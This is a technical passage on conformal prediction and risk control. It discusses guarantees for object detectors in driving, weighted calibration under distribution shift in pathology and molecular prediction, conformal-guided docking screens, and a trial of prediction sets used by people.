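Detectors can miss a very large number of objects. In a 2023 test by Oksuz and colleagues, cited by Taylor and colleagues, a detector trained on one driving dataset and used on another missed 58% of the objects at its chosen threshold, and 13% of its detections were false. Even a perfect guarantee for the matched boxes would have covered fewer than half of the objects on the road.

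Calibrating the score threshold as well solves this problem. For each calibration image, the loss is the share of true objects without a matching box above the threshold. Lowering the threshold keeps more boxes and never increases the loss, so conformal risk control applies. With 100 calibration images and a limit of 20%, the developer chooses the highest threshold at which the average loss is at most 19.2%. On average, the detector then misses at most 20% of the objects in a new image from the same source.

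Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, extended risk control to choices made in sequence. Their method, SeqCRC, first calibrates the score threshold, then the box margins and class sets for the remaining detections. On COCO, Taylor and colleagues reproduced settings with risk limits of 2% for the first step, 5% for the boxes, 5% for the classes and 10% overall. The box limit must be larger than the first because it also covers objects lost in the first step.

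Taylor and colleagues ran four of the 92 published configurations for one detector, using 2,500 images for calibration and 2,500 for testing. The overall loss was between 8.3% and 10.0%, close to the limit. The software kept 11.5 boxes per image in two configurations and 18 in the other two. The average class set ranged from 0.75 classes to 67 of the 80 possible ones, so some of the valid results were useless for identifying objects.

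The reproduction also revealed a probable software fault. In one configuration, the published boxes had a stretch (a measure of how much they grow) of 3.87, but Taylor and colleagues got 1.30. They suspect that the original code misplaced boxes when it processed several images at once. When they reran a different configuration on 300 test images in batches of eight, its stretch rose from 1.24 to 4.70, close to the published 4.54. The guarantee did not expose the fault because calibration had widened the margins enough to compensate for the misplaced boxes.

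Calibrating the threshold can't help when the detector produces no candidate box for an object at any score. On the driving images that Taylor and colleagues used, 11% to 18% of objects had no matching box even at a threshold of 0.001. Meeting a 10% limit on missed objects would therefore require a better detector. An earlier method by Andéol and colleagues, for railway signals, kept the threshold fixed and enlarged the boxes until they also covered missed signals. This fails when an image has no boxes to enlarge, and two of the three detectors in that study couldn't meet the limit.

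Detecting more objects also produces more false alarms. Taylor and colleagues set a 20% limit on missed objects, used a separate threshold for each kind of weather and light, and measured between 1.6 and 117 false alarms per image. At the upper end, the detector would still miss nearly one real object in five, and a car that braked for every false alarm could not drive.

Taylor and colleagues therefore propose that the user choose how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed object. Call this number λ, and let p be the probability that a detection is real. Keeping the detection costs 1 − p false alarms on average, and discarding it costs λp. Keeping it is therefore cheaper when

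p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ).

With λ = 10, the software keeps every detection with at least a 9.1% chance of being real. This makes the trade-off explicit, but it doesn't limit the share of missed objects. Taylor and colleagues plan to restore that limit by applying risk control to λ.

### From one object to a whole drive

Even a guarantee that accounts for missed objects is usually an average over objects or images, while a driver needs the predictions to be right for the whole scene. Suppose an image contains ten objects and each has a 95% chance of being inside its predicted box. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are inside their boxes is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Without independence, the chance could be anywhere from 50% to 95%.

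The developer can guarantee 95% coverage for all ten objects together by requiring 99.5% for each, which takes at least 199 calibration objects and usually much larger margins. Alternatively, the developer can score each image by its largest error. Each image then counts as one calibration example, however many objects it contains, and one badly placed box can determine its score.

The choice of average also affects which mistakes count most. Taylor and colleagues average the share of missed objects over images, so missing one of two pedestrians on an otherwise empty road counts as much as missing 15 of 30 in a crowd. An average over objects would give the crowded image 15 times the weight of the other.

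A camera produces many frames a second, so even a small error rate per frame produces frequent errors. At ten frames a second, a 1% error rate means an average of one error every ten seconds, or 360 an hour. If errors were independent, the chance of a minute without any would be 0.2%.

Software that tracks objects over time can fill in a single missing frame, so many of these errors might be harmless if they are isolated. If errors were independent, three bad frames in a row would occur only about once in 28 hours. But a cyclist who is hard to see in one frame is usually hard to see in the next, so the same 1% error rate could also mean one failure of 30 consecutive frames every five minutes. Such a failure lasts three seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 42 metres.

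A per-frame guarantee can't distinguish between these two patterns. To tell them apart, the developer has to treat each stretch of driving as one example and score it by its worst error. An hour of video has 36,000 frames, but it then provides far fewer calibration examples.

### From perception to the vehicle's behaviour

Recorded images come from the positions the original driver chose. Once a network steers, its errors take the car to places the recording doesn't cover. Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, warn that safety estimates based on another controller's decisions may therefore be inaccurate. They tested complete runs in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a network that turned small camera images directly into steering angles.

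In each run, the car either stays within the safety boundaries or leaves them. The tester needs 738 runs, according to the two-sided Hoeffding bound, to estimate the probability of leaving them to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. The tester doesn't need a separate guarantee for the perception system, because any perception error that matters shows up in the car's path.

Michelmore and colleagues used Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights instead of one fixed set. Drawing several sets of weights shows how much the network's possible outputs differ. If half of them steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, their average steers the car into the obstacle. Their system slowed the car when the outputs differed mildly. When they differed strongly, it stopped the car and alerted the operator to take over.

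In a test with a stationary car ahead in unfamiliar conditions, this rule raised the estimated probability of a safe run from 0% to 90%. On a roundabout, without the rule, the estimates were 91%, 77% and 58% for three ways of training the network. The network that scored 58% had a perfect record in the conditions it was trained in, and rain accounted for much of its decline. All these estimates have a margin of 5 percentage points, so an estimate of 100% would still allow a failure rate of up to one in 20. If all 738 runs were safe, the zero-failure formula from earlier would lower that limit to 0.4%, but only for that simulator and that stretch of road.

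Other methods pass the perception bounds on to the software that plans the route. *Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments* (Yang, Lee and Han, 2025) predicts where each moving obstacle will be over the next few time steps and draws a circle around each predicted position, using conformal prediction to set the radius. The method divides the allowed error among the time steps, so a total of 5% over ten steps allows 0.5% for each circle. The planner then chooses a path that stays outside the circles.

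The guarantee covers only obstacles the planner takes into account, and the planner saves computation by ignoring those with a low estimated risk. The guarantee also assumes that obstacles don't react to the vehicle. This is doubtful in traffic, where other drivers brake or swerve when a car pulls out. Yang and colleagues tested the method only in simulation.

Wider margins don't necessarily make a vehicle safer. In simulated tests of an indoor robot, Kumar and colleagues found that a fixed conformal margin kept the robot about 0.35 metres from the nearest obstacle, with a success rate of 87.8%. Their learned margins reduced that distance to about 0.29 metres but raised the success rate to 91.5%. The learned margins were narrow in open areas and wide near doorways and corners.

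Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, combine a statistical bound on perception with a proof about the vehicle's motion. One of their two test cases is a model of a racing car at one-tenth scale, which uses laser measurements to take a corner. Perception errors are largest near the corner, so a single bound for the whole track would be far too cautious on the straights. The method works as follows:

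1. The developer simulates thousands of runs with the actual controller and records the true state of the car and the perception error at every time step.
2. An optimiser uses some of the runs to divide the track into regions and to share the total error of 5% among them.
3. For each region, the developer takes the largest perception error in each of the remaining runs and sets a conformal bound on it.
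4. A verification program computes every position the car could reach if the perception error in each region took any value within its bound.
5. If none of these positions touches a wall, the car completes the corner safely with a probability of at least 95%.

The fourth step is deterministic, so the guarantee can fail only if a perception error exceeds its bound, and the probability that this happens at any point in a run is at most 5%. Each run gives one score per region, so the guarantee holds however strongly errors in consecutive frames depend on each other.

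Geng and colleagues used 1,000 runs to choose the regions, 1,000 to set the bounds and 2,000 for testing. With nine regions, the perception errors stayed within their bounds in 97.5% of test runs, and the verifier proved that the car would stay at least 21 cm from the walls. This was only 1 cm more than with an earlier method, whose bounds depend on time instead of position. On a simpler problem with a blurred camera image, the best version reduced the total size of the reachable sets by 21%.

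The proof for the nine regions took 212 hours of computation for five seconds of driving, mostly because the verifier has to follow the many possible sequences of left and right steering commands separately. Merging similar sequences more aggressively cut the time to 74 hours and reduced the proven distance by only 1 cm, but cutting the time further to 49 hours reduced the distance to 9 cm.

Counting collisions would take much less computation. If none of the 2,000 test runs had hit a wall, the zero-failure formula would put the collision rate below 0.15% with 95% confidence, a far lower limit than 5%. Unlike a collision count, the proof gives a minimum distance from the walls and covers every combination of errors within the bounds, including those that never occurred in the simulated runs. But its equations for the car's motion assume that the tyres never slip, and a real car's tyres can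 slip if it takes a corner too fast, even if its perception is perfect.

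## Tests with small calibration sets and changed conditions

Most of the retrospective studies split their data at random. Some researchers have made the test harder by using very few calibration examples, or by using test examples from another clinic, from another family of molecules or recorded in worse weather.

### Ten calibration patches

Kladny and colleagues trained their colon-tissue classifier on 10,000 patches and divided the remaining patches in two. They drew many calibration sets of 10, 50 or 200 patches from one part and measured the coverage each set gave on the other. The target coverage was 90%. With 10 patches, average coverage was above the target, but 19% of the calibration sets gave coverage below 85%. With 200 patches, no set gave coverage below 85%.

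The result agrees with the theorem, which guarantees coverage only on average over calibration sets. With ten patches and a 90% target, the threshold is the highest of the ten scores. Coverage is below 85% only if all ten scores are among the lowest 85% of scores, which has probability 0.85¹⁰, or 19.7%. Half of all calibration sets give coverage above 93%, which offsets the sets with low coverage in the average but doesn't help a clinic that drew one of those sets. The Beta law of coverage gives the corresponding figures for larger sets, provided the patches are independent.

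| Calibration patches | Average coverage | Chance of coverage below 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.9% | 19.7% |
| 50 | 90.2% | 11.2% |
| 200 | 90.0% | 1.5% |

A clinic can get a guarantee that holds for its own calibration set by raising the threshold. Ten patches are too few for this, because the threshold is already the highest score and can't be raised further. With 29 patches, using the highest score gives at least 90% coverage with 95% confidence, because 0.9²⁹ is just below 5% (the same formula as for clean trials). Average coverage then rises to 96.7%, so the prediction sets are larger than a 90% target requires.

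With 200 calibration patches, the ordinary threshold gives at least 85% coverage with 98.5% confidence. A clinic that requires at least 89% coverage with 95% confidence would need roughly 2,500 patches. Kladny and colleagues consider guarantees of this kind meaningful only for very large calibration sets, which seems too pessimistic for a clinic that can tolerate a moderate shortfall in coverage.

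### Slides from another clinic

More calibration patches don't help if they come from different clinics than the patches being tested. Mehrtens and colleagues used 50 slides with marked tumour regions from five clinics. They trained five networks on patches from three of the clinics to tell tumour from normal tissue, and calibrated each network ten times on 1,000 patches. On new patches from the same three clinics, the networks classified 97.6% correctly and coverage met its target. On patches from the other two clinics, coverage fell below the target, as it did when Olsson and colleagues changed the scanner. Mehrtens and colleagues show the size of the shortfall only as curves.

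They recalibrated on 1,000 labelled patches from the two new clinics, and coverage returned to the target. These patches probably came from the same slides as the test patches. If so, the test was easier than real use, where the next patch comes from a new patient. They also pooled the two clinics, so the result doesn't show that each clinic reached the target separately. They say that recalibrating for every new clinic could be a very large burden.

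Coverage also failed when they resampled the original test patches to change the proportion of tumours, although every patch came from a familiar clinic. Similarly, a clinic that used the spinal study's threshold to grade only the three lowest discs would get coverage of about 85% instead of 90%, even with identical scanners and patients.

### Compounds with new core structures

Drug discovery researchers usually imitate new chemistry by splitting the data by scaffold, the rings and links left after a molecule's side chains are removed. Srivastava and Kassetty trained a model to predict lipophilicity on 2,499 compounds and tested it on 832 whose scaffolds each occurred only once in the data set. They calibrated the same model twice, once on 441 compounds that shared scaffolds with the training set and once on 428 with new scaffolds. The target was 90%, and the figures are averages over 18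 runs.

| Calibration compounds | Test compounds | Coverage | Average interval width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 90.5% | 2.81 |
| Familiar scaffolds | New scaffolds | 84.1% | 2.67 |
| New scaffolds | New scaffolds | 90.4% | 3.08 |

The model's typical error was 0.66 on a random split and 0.78 on new scaffolds. Calibration on familiar compounds underestimated the error on new scaffolds, so the intervals were too narrow. Calibrating on new scaffolds raised coverage by 6.3 percentage points and widened the intervals by 15%. Coverage fell short by similar amounts at other targets. With familiar calibration compounds, it was 90.5% for a 95% target and 73.6% for an 80% target.

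An interval 3.08 units wide is wide for this property. The measured values have a standard deviation of 1.20, so if they followed a bell curve, an interval about 3.95 units wide would cover 90% of compounds without any model.

A change of scaffold doesn't always reduce coverage. In the same study's blood-brain barrier task, calibration on familiar scaffolds gave 96.8% coverage on new ones. Part of the excess over the target came from a rule that replaced every empty set with the most probable answer, but coverage was still 94.5% without it. The compounds with new scaffolds were apparently easier to classify. The team could not have counted on that, and the coverage guarantee did not apply to these compounds.

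Splitting by date is closer to what a company does, since its chemists apply models built on past data to new compounds. Srivastava and Kassetty cite a 2022 study of toxicity data by Morger and colleagues, which found that conformal prediction lost its validity as the data drifted. The fix was to include data closer to the test set in the calibration set, which is also what calibrating on new scaffolds does.

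A laboratory can make such recalibration routine by keeping a window of its most recent labelled cases and recomputing the threshold whenever results arrive. *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (2022), a survey, describes EnbPI, a method for time series that uses a window of fixed length. With a window of 500 cases and 50 new results a week, replacing all the old data takes ten weeks. A shorter window adapts to changes faster but makes coverage less stable. EnbPI assumes that conditions stay roughly constant from the start of the window to the next case.

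It also assumes that the recent labels are representative. Chemists mostly test compounds that the model ranked highly, so their latest assay results are a poor calibration set for the compounds they haven't tested.

### Reweighting the calibration scores

If a hospital has only unlabelled patches from a new clinic, it can sometimes reuse its old calibration set by giving more weight to the patches that resemble the new ones. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, proved that this restores the coverage guarantee under three assumptions. A patch with a given appearance must have the same chance of being each tissue type as before, although the mix of patches may change. Every kind of patch at the new clinic must also be possible in the calibration data. The hospital must also know the density ratio w(x), which measures how common an input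 x is at the new clinic relative to the calibration data.

The hospital then computes a separate threshold for each new patch:

1. It computes w for every calibration patch and for the new patch.
2. It divides each of these weights by their total, so that the shares add up to 100%.
3. It assigns the new patch's share to an infinitely high score, since the true score is unknown.
4. It takes as the threshold the lowest calibration score with at most 10% of the total weight above it.

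Suppose 20% of patches at the old clinic and 50% at the new one are blurred. A blurred patch has w = 50/20 = 2.5 and a sharp one has w = 50/80 = 0.625. The calibration set contains 80 sharp patches and 19 blurred ones, and the new patch is blurred. Including the new patch, the weights add up to 80 × 0.625 + 20 × 2.5 = 100, so each weight is also a percentage of the total. The scores in the table are invented.

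| Rank from the top | Score | Patch | Weight | Total weight above this score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New patch | Infinite | Blurred | 2.5% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.97 | Blurred | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 0.95 | Sharp | 0.625% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.94 | Blurred | 2.5% | 5.625% |
| 4 | 0.92 | Sharp | 0.625% | 8.125% |
| 5 | 0.91 | Blurred | 2.5% | 8.75% |
| 6 | 0.90 | Sharp | 0.625% | 11.25% |
| 7 | 0.89 | Sharp | 0.625% | 11.875% |
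| 8 | 0.88 | Sharp | 0.625% | 12.5% |
| 9 | 0.86 | Blurred | 2.5% | 13.125% |
| 10 | 0.85 | Sharp | 0.625% | 15.625% |

The threshold is 0.91. The ordinary rule would set it at 0.85, the 90th smallest of the 99 scores, but 15.6% of the weight lies above that score. With a threshold of 0.91, the prediction set contains every tissue type with a probability of at least 0.09, instead of 0.15. For a sharp new patch, the same calculation gives a threshold of 0.90, because the patch's own weight is smaller.

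Reweighting makes the calibration set less informative. A common rule of thumb for its effective size is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights),

which here is 97.5²/150, or about 63 patches instead of 99. If blurred patches had been much rarer in the calibration set, a handful of them would have determined the threshold.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 noise measurements from aircraft wing sections. They resampled the test data to create a known shift and repeated the experiment 5,000 times, aiming for 90% coverage. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of cases without the shift and 82.2% with it. Reweighting with the true density ratio raised coverage to 90.8%, though coverage varied more between splits than it had without the shift.

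### Estimated density ratios

In practice the density ratio is unknown, but a developer can estimate it by training a classifier to distinguish the calibration inputs from the new ones. If the classifier gives an input a probability η of being new, the estimated ratio is proportional to η/(1 − η). This estimate is unstable when η is near 1. Raising η from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the input's weight by about ten, so one overconfident prediction can largely determine the threshold.

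In *KMM-CP*, Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026) proposed a steadier method called kernel mean matching. It chooses the weights directly, without a classifier, so that the weighted calibration molecules match the new ones on average across a large family of features. No weight may exceed 30. A selective version also drops new molecules that have too few similar calibration molecules. In their experiments, it made predictions for half of the test set.

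The methods were tested on five molecular classification tasks. In each, the test set was the 15% of molecules furthest from the centre of the data. The table gives the gap between actual and target coverage in percentage points, averaged over targets from 50% to 90%.

| Task | No correction | Classifier weights | Kernel mean matching | Selective version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to DNA (AMES) | 16.6 | 10.2 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
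| Toxicity (Tox21) | 40.9 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| Blood-brain barrier | 42.4 | 39.6 | 31.9 | 21.3 |
| Heart channel (hERG) | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Activity against HIV | 18.5 | 29.7 | 8.7 | 1.3 |

The targets average 70%, so if coverage was too low at every target, uncorrected coverage on the blood-brain barrier task averaged only about 28%. Srivastava and Kassetty found coverage above the target when predicting the same property with a different model and split. Knowing which property is being predicted is evidently little help in estimating how much a shift will harm coverage.

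Classifier weights greatly reduced the gap on the Tox21 task but widened it on the HIV task. Laghuvarapu and colleagues report that the selective version of kernel mean matching reduced the average gap by 55% compared with an earlier method based on density estimates. But it made predictions for only half the molecules, while the earlier method covered all of them. Kernel mean matching without selection, which is a fairer comparison, reduced the gap by 19% on the full test set. The selective version may still suit a laboratory that can send the other molecules straight to an assay.

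When the weights are estimated, the exact guarantee no longer holds. Laghuvarapu and colleagues instead prove a bound on the coverage error. The bound depends on how well the weighted data match the new data and on the effective sample size. At 95% confidence, the part due to sample size is about 6.2 divided by the square root of the effective size. To keep that part below 5 percentage points, a laboratory would need an effective size of about 15,500. Most data sets are too small for this, so the evidence for the method is its test results.

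### Correcting for a different mix of labels

If the new clinic sees more tumours, but its tumours and normal tissue look like those at the old clinic, the weights should depend on the true label instead of the image. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that the weighted method works for both kinds of shift, with weights proportional to the relevant likelihood ratio. Separate thresholds for each label also work if every label has enough calibration examples.

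The hospital can estimate the new mix without labels. Suppose the classifier flags 90% of tumour patches and 5% of normal patches, and it flags 22% of all patches at the new clinic. If t is the share of tumours there, then

0.90t + 0.05(1 − t) = 0.22,

so t is 20%. If tumours made up 10% of the calibration data, each tumour patch gets a weight of 2 and each normal patch a weight of 80/90, or 0.89. The hospital then finds the weighted threshold as before. A new scanner that made the classifier flag more normal patches would also raise the 22%, and the hospital would mistake the change for extra disease.

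A measured property such as solubility has no fixed list of labels, so Lee, Jadamba and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Molecular Properties under Label Shift*, divided its range into bins and estimated the share of new compounds in each. They used 9,982 compounds and resampled the test data to favour the less soluble ones. The coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell well short of the 90% target. The table shows coverage and average interval length over 1,000 runs after correcting for the shift, using three ways of estimating the share of new compounds in each bin.

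| Estimate of the new mix | Coverage, 5 bins | Length, 5 bins | Coverage, 100 bins | Length, 100 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverting the model's error rates | 86.5% | 4.35 | 78.2% | 3.17 |
| The same, with regularization | 88.6% | 4.80 | 84.3% | 3.93 |
| Maximum likelihood | 89.9% | 5.16 | 85.8% | 4.19 |

Maximum likelihood with five bins almost reached the target coverage, but its intervals were the longest. The number of bins made a large difference, and a laboratory without labels from the new distribution couldn't tell which number worked because it couldn't measure coverage.

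*Split Conformal Prediction with Label-Shift-Adjusted Bayesian Scores* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a later study with the same lead author, varied the strength of the shift. Without a shift, coverage was 90.0% and the average interval length was 3.87. Under the strongest shift, weighting the residual scores gave 88.0% coverage and an average length of 5.82, which is 50% longer. Solubility is on a logarithmic scale, so the upper end of an interval of average length went from about 7,400 times the lower end to about 660,000 times, a range so wide that a chemist would learn very little from it.

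Correcting the prediction itself as well shortened the intervals. If insoluble compounds have become more common, the method moves each estimate towards lower solubility, and moves it further when the model is less certain. Under the strongest shift, this reduced the average length to 4.98, with 88.4% coverage. The method requires a model that outputs a probability distribution for each compound. The study used a bell curve, which keeps the calculation simple, and assumed that the density ratio rises or falls exponentially with solubility. The experiment created exactly that kind of shift, but shifts in real chemistry may take a different form.

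### Fog and darkness

Taylor and colleagues compared a single score threshold with separate thresholds for driving images taken in fog, rain, sand or snow, keeping their limit of 20% missed objects. The single threshold missed 25.1% of objects in fog and exceeded the limit there in 98% of 200 random splits. The separate thresholds brought the average miss rate to between 18.8% and 19.4% in every condition, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image.

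On a larger collection of driving images, a detector with a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night, above the 20% limit. Separate night thresholds brought the miss rate back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, the detector's equivalent of a wider interval.

Using a separate threshold for each condition assumes that images within each condition are exchangeable, and the car must correctly identify the condition it is in. Taylor and colleagues tried to estimate the weather from the camera alone and couldn't reliably distinguish fog from other conditions. If a car classifies fog as rain, it applies the wrong threshold, and the guarantee for fog no longer holds. The car could use the lowest threshold in all conditions, but it would then have more false alarms in good conditions.

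### Updating the threshold after every case

Gibbs and Candès introduced a method that needs no model of the shift, adaptive conformal inference, in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). It changes the tolerated error rate after each case:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)).

Here α is the long-run target miss rate, such as 10%, and α(t) is the rate used to set the threshold for case t. The term err(t) is 1 if the prediction set missed the truth and 0 if it didn't, and γ is a step size that the user chooses. With α = 10% and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers α(t) by 0.045, which makes the next set larger. A correct set raises it by 0.005, so nine correct sets balance one miss.

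The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After T cases, the total change in α(t) equals γ times the difference between αT and the number of misses. This change can't grow without limit. When α(t) is 0 or less, the method returns every possible answer and can't miss, so α(t) rises again. When it is 1 or more, the method returns an empty set and must miss, so α(t) falls. The miss rate therefore differs from 10% by at most

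(0.9 + γ) / (γT),

which is 1.9 percentage points for γ = 0.05 and 1,000 cases. *When World Models Lie* (2026) notes that the result puts no constraint on the distribution of the data. It therefore holds even if consecutive cases aren't exchangeable.

These adjustments can produce a run of useless sets. Suppose the tissue classifier starts at α(t) = 0.10 and misses three patches in a row. α(t) falls to −0.035, and the next eight sets contain all nine tissue types. A smaller γ avoids such jumps but reacts more slowly when the slides change. The method can also meet its long-run target with poor coverage for weeks and excellent coverage afterwards, so the target doesn't protect patients seen during the poor weeks.

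Gibbs and Candès also bounded coverage over shorter periods in 2021, but only by assuming that the size of the shift was known, the data followed a particular statistical model and the prediction model was fixed. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) removed these assumptions with a version of the method that adapts to changes in the size of the shift.

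The method needs the true answer after every prediction. One demonstration used county-level election results, which arrive one after another. A pathology laboratory could supply the answers if a pathologist still read every slide, but then the system would save little work. A car on the road cannot supply them, because it has no record of the pedestrians its detector missed.

### What unlabelled data can reveal

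A change in the inputs is the easiest shift to detect without labels. A hospital can train a classifier to distinguish its calibration patches from the new ones and test it on held-out patches. If the classifier does better than chance, the inputs have changed. Olsson and colleagues needed at most 49 biopsies for the test they ran on their system's predictions. But a detectable change may be harmless, as in the blood-brain barrier task with new scaffolds, so detecting one is a reason to check coverage but doesn't show how far coverage has fallen.

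A change in the mix of diagnoses also changes the model's predictions. Unlabelled data are often not enough to determine whether the predictions changed because disease became more common or because the scanner is different, and each cause requires different weights.

No test on unlabelled inputs can detect a change in the relation between inputs and labels. If pathologists adopt a new grading rule, or a chemist switches to an assay that gives higher readings, the images and molecules look the same as before. Reweighting can't correct for such a change, because it assumes that the relation has stayed the same.

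A small random sample of new labels can detect a loss of coverage from any of these causes. Suppose a laboratory with a 90% target labels 100 new patches and investigates further if the prediction sets miss the correct label for 16 or more of them. If coverage is still 90%, the chance of a false alarm is about 4%. The laboratory has an 87% chance of noticing a drop to 80%, but only a 43% chance of noticing a drop to 85%.

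## Prospective experiments with assays, clinicians and vehicles

In a prospective experiment, researchers act on a model's predictions and then observe the result, which stored data can't show.

### Choosing which compounds to dock

Chemical suppliers now list billions of compounds that they have never made but can synthesise on order. To search these lists for a compound that binds to a protein, chemists use docking, in which a program fits a model of each molecule into the protein's binding site and scores the fit. Ahmed and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient iterative virtual screening with Apache Spark and conformal prediction*, searched a library of about 2.2 million molecules and saved time by using conformal prediction to select those likely to score well and docking only those. Luttens, Cabeza de Vaca and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid traversal of vast chemical space using machine learning-guided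 docking screens*, applied the idea to 3.5 billion molecules and then tested some of the selected compounds in the laboratory.

Their first screen looked for compounds that bind to the D2 dopamine receptor, a target for psychiatric and neurological drugs:

1. They started with a supplier's list of 12.3 billion compounds and kept the 3.54 billion that were small and not too fat-soluble.
2. They docked a random million of these and labelled the top-scoring 1% "virtual actives".
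3. They trained five classifiers to recognise virtual actives from the molecules' structures. Each learned from 80% of the million and used the other 20% for calibration, separately for virtual actives and inactives.
4. They ran the classifiers on the whole library and took the median of the five p-values for each label. At an error rate of 0.5%, 24 million compounds received "virtual active" as their only label.
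5. They ranked these compounds by the difference between their two p-values and docked the top 5 million.
6. They grouped the 100,000 best-scoring compounds by similarity, looked at the best one in each group, and ordered 31 that differed from known dopamine drugs. The supplier made them in four to five weeks.

The first million dockings, the training and the 3.5 billion predictions took about 2,500 core-hours (one processor core running for an hour), and the 5 million dockings took another 10,344. Luttens and colleagues report a 568-fold reduction in computing time, which implies that docking the whole library would have taken about 7.3 million core-hours. They also report a reduction of more than 1,000-fold, which is consistent with docking only 1 million selected compounds. Neither figure seems to include preparing the molecules for docking, which took about 18 processor-seconds each,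 or 25,000 processor-hours for 5 million. Including it would roughly triple the workflow's computing time but hardly change the ratio, since a full screen would have to prepare every compound too.

### Docking scores and binding

The conformal guarantee in this workflow limits how often the classifiers mislabel compounds whose docking scores would be in the top 1%, and how often they mislabel the rest. It does not cover whether a compound binds to the receptor.

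The screen worked well by the first measure. Of the 5 million compounds docked, 49% scored above the threshold, compared with 1% of random compounds. All 31 compounds that the chemists ordered came from the top of this list, so the classifiers had labelled them all correctly. In the laboratory, 2 of the 31 bound to the receptor at the test concentration of 10 micromolar, a hit rate of 6% (95% confidence interval about 1% to 21%). Both activated the receptor fully in cells. Their binding constants were 3.0 and 3.8 micromolar, which makes them starting points for chemists to improve.

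Luttens and colleagues note that this hit rate is similar to those from smaller libraries, and suggest that docking accuracy may now be the limiting factor. A better guarantee on the docking score would not make docking more accurate. They did not order a comparison group of compounds chosen by another method, so the experiment shows that the workflow can find binders with little computation, but not that conformal prediction finds more of them than an ordinary ranking would.

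The second screen looked for a harder combination, compounds that activate the dopamine receptor and also block the A2A adenosine receptor, which might treat Parkinson's disease. Fewer than 0.02% of a random million compounds were in the top 1% for both receptors, compared with 3.8% of the 5 million selected from a library of 3.1 billion. The chemists ordered 45 compounds and tested them on the adenosine receptor first. Luttens and colleagues report four that bound to it but number only three, and one of these also bound to the dopamine receptor. It bound weakly to both, with binding constants of about 20 and 14 micromolar.

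### What the docking guarantee leaves out

The first screen found only about 7% of the virtual actives in the library, although the error rate was 0.5%. The 5 million docked compounds included about 2.5 million virtual actives, out of an expected 35 million or so. At such a low error rate the method gives many compounds both labels, which counts as correct, but the chemists did not dock those compounds. They also left out most of the compounds labelled only "virtual active", using a ranking that has no guarantee.

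Losing most of the virtual actives matters little if the screen keeps the best-scoring ones. Luttens and colleagues tested whether it does on about 234 million compounds with known docking scores. Over 90% of the 10,000 best-scoring compounds were in the top-ranked 3% of the library for the adenosine receptor and the top 5% for the dopamine receptor. The prospective screen docked only 0.14% of its library, so it may have missed a larger share of the best compounds.

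In the same check, the selection for the dopamine receptor missed 12% of the virtual actives, although the error rate was set to 8%. The proof that separate calibration limits the misses in each class to 8% covers a single predictor, but this workflow takes the median p-value of five. Each predictor's p-value falls below 8% for at most 8% of the virtual actives, so on average at most 0.4 of the five p-values are below 8%. The median is below 8% only if at least three of them are, which can happen for at most 0.4/3, or about 13%, of the virtual actives. The measured 12% is within this weaker limit.

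### Prediction sets and human accuracy

A prediction set often contains several answers, and somebody has to choose one. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a preregistered randomized trial to find out whether the sets help people choose. They recruited 450 people online and assigned each to one of three tasks. In each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three most probable answers, and 50 saw a conformal set. They calibrated the conformal sets to about the same coverage as the lists of three, and told participants what that coverage was.

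The tasks were naming an everyday object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in an online comment, and classifying a name in a sentence, for example as a company or a politician. The table shows the effect of conformal sets on accuracy, measured in between-participant standard deviations.

| Task | Model's accuracy alone | Average conformal set | Effect compared with no help | Effect compared with lists of three |
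|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (20 options) | 83.3% | 1.68 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions (10 options) | 67.2% | 2.49 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names (20 options) | 91.1% | 1.82 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The improvement over no help is very unlikely to be due to chance, with p-values of 0.00005 or lower. The evidence that conformal sets beat fixed lists is weaker. Two of the three p-values are 0.01 and 0.02, which would not be significant after a strict correction for the nine accuracy comparisons in the trial. But accuracy was higher with conformal sets on all three tasks, so the difference is probably real. On the emotions task, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with lists of three, even though the lists contained the correct answer slightly more often.

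Most of the benefit came from sets with a single answer. Cresswell and colleagues repeated the emotions task with 50 new people and a less efficient conformal method, which raised the average set size from 2.49 to 2.77 at the same coverage target. Accuracy fell to 56.9%. People did about as well as before on sets of a given size, but fewer sets had a single answer.

The sets did not reliably save time. People who saw them classified names clearly faster, but on the emotions task the group without help was fastest on average.

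People with conformal sets also did worse than the model alone on two of the three tasks. On emotions, always giving the model's first choice would have scored 67%, eight points more than the average participant with a set. People beat the model only on the objects task, and they did so even without help. But the model was poor at recognising bandages, batteries, blankets, buckets and mobile phones, and people who saw its sets tended to do worse on these objects than people who saw no sets. This comparison was not preregistered. Coverage also varies between groups of patients, so the sets could mislead doctors most often about the patients for whom the model works worst.

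### When the sets make people less accurate

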